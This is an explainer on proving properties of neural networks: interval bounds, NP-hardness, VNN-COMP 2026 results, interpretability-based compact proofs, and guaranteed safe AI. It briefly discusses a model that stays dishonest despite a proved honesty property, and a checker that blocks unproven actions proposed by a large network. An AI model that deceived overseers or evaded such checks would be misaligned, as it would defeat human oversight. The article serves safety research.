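The halving-and-tripling rule is easy to run but hard to prove things about. Computers have tried every starting number up to about 3 × 10²⁰, and all of them eventually reach 1. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number does, and it is still open according to ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics. The site lists a partial result from September 2026: at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. The number 27 is not one of them, because it takes 111 steps and its limit is about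 34.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove something about a network is to work out how small and how large each number inside it can get. Suppose both inputs of the XOR network can be anything between 0 and 1, and someone wants to prove that the output stays in this range too. The network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's sum, x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
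| First neuron's output | 0 | 2 |
| Second neuron's sum, x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second neuron's output | 0 | 1 |
| Network's output | 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 | 2 − 2 × 0 = 2 |

This proves that the output stays between −2 and 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. An output of −2 would require the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 1. That can't happen, because the second neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the first neuron then outputs 2. Interval bounds don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

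Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. For inputs in this range, the network computes x₁ + x₂ if that sum is at most 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ if it is at least 1. These cases cover every input, and the result is between 0 and 1 in both, which completes the proof.

Loose interval bounds get looser with depth. In the chain of tent maps, where each copy of the XOR network feeds both inputs of the next, every copy's output is between 0 and 1, but the calculated upper bound is 2 after one copy, 4 after two, and more than a million after 20.

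### The number of cases

Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so a network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. In the chain of 20 tent maps, more than a million combinations occur, one for each straight piece. A network with 300 neurons could have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A clever method might skip most of these cases, but probably not for every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. This means the problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Here, checking a proposed input takes only one run of the network.

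The proof by Katz and colleagues turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving such a puzzle means deciding which statements are true (1) and which are false (0) so that every condition holds. A condition might be "at least one of a, b and c is true". The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 if that condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a condition contains "not a", the network uses 1 − a instead of a. The network then adds up the results, so with 100 conditions it can output 100 only if the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues add further neurons to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method for checking whether any given network can produce a particular output would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with every other problem in the same class.

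Whether these problems have a fast method is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Most complexity theorists expect that no such method exists. The exponential-time hypothesis, now refuted, would have implied that the hardest networks take exponential time, but the NP-completeness result doesn't depend on it.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and trained networks may be easier to prove things about. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 neurons, for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their program could ignore many neurons, so it had to split on relatively few.

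A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so checking each piece would eventually answer any question of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied. The obstacle is how long this would take. Rice's theorem, from 1953, does not rule out such checks, although people sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can verify AI. It states that no single method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. The theorem relies on programs that might run forever, whereas a single pass through a network always ends.

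Rice's theorem does become relevant if a language model can write unlimited notes and read them back, because the model could then imitate any program. Even so, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program, as with the proof that the sorting program always works.

### What current verifiers can prove

Programs that verify networks compete every year in VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, writes each bound as a linear formula in the inputs, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that interval bounds lose. It splits into cases only where these bounds are too loose. Its results on five of the benchmarks were:

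| Networks | Weights per network | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks are the ones from 2017. Some questions about them originally took days to answer or could not be answered before the run was stopped, but the winner now answers all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each.

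For image networks, researchers usually try to prove that one particular picture keeps its label when its pixels change slightly. In the vision transformer tests, each colour value could change by one step on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a proof applies only to that picture and its near-copies.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG16 property it was given. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons in the same state. Transformers are harder because attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. The people who chose the transformer properties had also removed the easy ones.

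Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the question setters had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a wrong answer. ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results in other tests, so I would not rely much on its perfect score.

Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGG16 and about 37 million times as many as the largest of these vision transformers. The nearest results for language models concern GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings about GPT-2's attention heads still hold when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Earlier research had found two heads in the first layer that detect repeated words. For the smallest changes tested, Zhang and colleagues could prove in all 60 prompts that one head kept attending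 to the same word, but could prove this for the other head in only one prompt.

Those proofs cover a single layer. For the whole network, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so the results are not full proofs. The permitted changes are also tiny. Even changes larger than those in the smallest test went only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so these guarantees don't extend to any other actual text.

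### Proofs that use an explanation

The chain of 20 tent maps has over a million cases, but anyone who knows how it is built can prove that it keeps numbers between 0 and 1 by checking only the two cases of a single map. If one map keeps numbers in that range, its output is a valid input for the next, so the same proof applies to every map in the chain.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about trained networks in this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as writing a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a level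 of performance the network is guaranteed to reach.

There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could also try them all. This table compares the average results of several proofs:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
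| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the paths | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Because attention takes weighted averages, the network's results on these inputs limit how badly it can do on mixtures of them. The proof is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and loses less than 5 percentage points.

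The shorter proofs lose much more because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. With a cruder method of bounding them, the guarantee in the last row falls from 61% to 0.0003%, although the networks are as accurate as before. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle to short proofs.

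*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the method to modular addition and to group operations, where Wu and colleagues calculated guarantees for the shuffles of five cups. In both cases, more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. One possible remedy is to build the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but shares its features across layers.

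### Finding circuits and estimating errors

A proof that relies on a circuit requires finding that circuit first. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many natural versions of this search, such as finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable under standard assumptions. Several remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

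It is easier to find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the behaviour fails. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that was left just before its removal. Binary search can find such a point among 100,000 neurons in about 17 tests by repeatedly halving the range in which a failure must occur. But the resulting circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explores automated searches for circuits with provable guarantees.

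ARC has proposed replacing proofs with heuristic arguments. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, in case they all point the same way. If the effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically only about 100. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed presuming that quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then revising the estimate.

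Such an estimate could be useful for failures too rare to show up in tests. A failure that occurs once in a trillion inputs will almost certainly not appear in a million random trials. But the effects may line up in just the unusual situations people are worried about, and a heuristic argument would not account for this until someone noticed the connection. These estimates can also be hard to obtain. ARC's researchers were looking for an estimate, not a proof, when they failed to explain the network of 432 weights.

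### Properties that nobody can state exactly

More computing power would help with some of these problems, but a proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Nobody knows how to write "the model is honest" as a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs. Even when a property is easy to state, such as "the model never outputs this password", proving it for a large language model is far beyond current methods.

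One attempt to define honesty might be that the model never asserts something it represents as false. To make this exact, researchers would have to specify which patterns of internal activity count as representing a statement as false. If they label these patterns wrongly, they could prove the theorem and still have a dishonest model. Interpretability therefore helps researchers state properties as well as prove them.

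The sentence filters in VNN-COMP show how much a formal statement can leave out. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can disclose that it isn't. The test's designers collected paraphrases of each question and used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all these points. The property to be proved is that the filter classifies every point in the box as such a question.

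The box contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside it. A proof also covers only the small, 4,000-weight filter, not the language model that produces the numbers. It doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully once the filter has recognised the question.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs that would once have taken specialists years. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the proof that month. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a fairly small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

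This could make a large difference where the main obstacle is the labour of writing proofs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its original proof of correctness, completed in 2009, was about 200,000 lines long. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to prove theorems about seL4. AI could similarly write the compact proofs that researchers have so far written by hand.

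AI can also build better verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which placed second at VNN-COMP. It answered 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and received no penalties for wrong answers.

However, even a perfect prover can't prove a false property. For the sentence filters, 662 of the 1,080 properties had counterexamples, so those networks needed changing. A true property may have no short proof if it depends on thousands of irregularities that happen to cancel out. It may also have no proof at all from the given axioms, as in Legg's incompleteness theorem. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it expresses what they wanted.

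### Restricting how systems are built

Training could produce a network that contains something as hard to analyse as the Collatz rule. The argument for building AI with restrictions from the start, as engineers build secure software, is that the right methods would never create anything so hard to analyse. The sorting program is a small example, because its proof depends on the kind of swap its author chose.

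Researchers have tried this with image networks by adding a penalty for loose bounds to the training objective. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained this way on small photographs with ten categories:

| Permitted change per colour value | Correct on the original pictures | Correct, with proof that the label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 84% | 66% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57% | 35% |

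Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these pictures correctly, so the guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy. Even for these networks, the winning verifier left between 1% and 7% of pictures undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) restricts a network more directly, by using a human-readable program as a circuit's attention mechanism. A solver can then confirm that a claim about the circuit holds for every input in a declared range, or return a counterexample. The work is limited to claims about particular circuits and does not aim to verify whole language models.

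David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the most ambitious version of this idea, "guaranteed safe AI", in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI's behaviour is acceptable according to the model. The proof need not be about the weights, so the network could remain as hard to understand as it is now. For instance, a large network could propose actions, and a simple checker could block any action that lacks a valid proof of safety.

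Critics reply that this moves the difficulty into the model of the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things, and that nobody has models of people or living cells detailed enough for the guarantees advocates hope for. Even computers can depart from their formal models. In 2018, researchers revealed that many processors leaked secrets through small timing differences that ordinary proofs about software had left out.

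A proof may not need a complete model of the world if the model's assumptions are cautious. Engineers checking an aircraft controller, for example, can assume stronger winds than any on record. A cautious assumption is harder to find for a system that talks to people, because almost any sentence could harm someone in some circumstances, and a checker that guarded against every such harm would block nearly everything.

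The approach looks most promising for software, because programming languages can have exact definitions. A network that nobody understands could write a program together with a proof that the program never reads another user's files. A proof-checking program could then check the proof without any information about the network. Someone would still have to define "another user's files" correctly.
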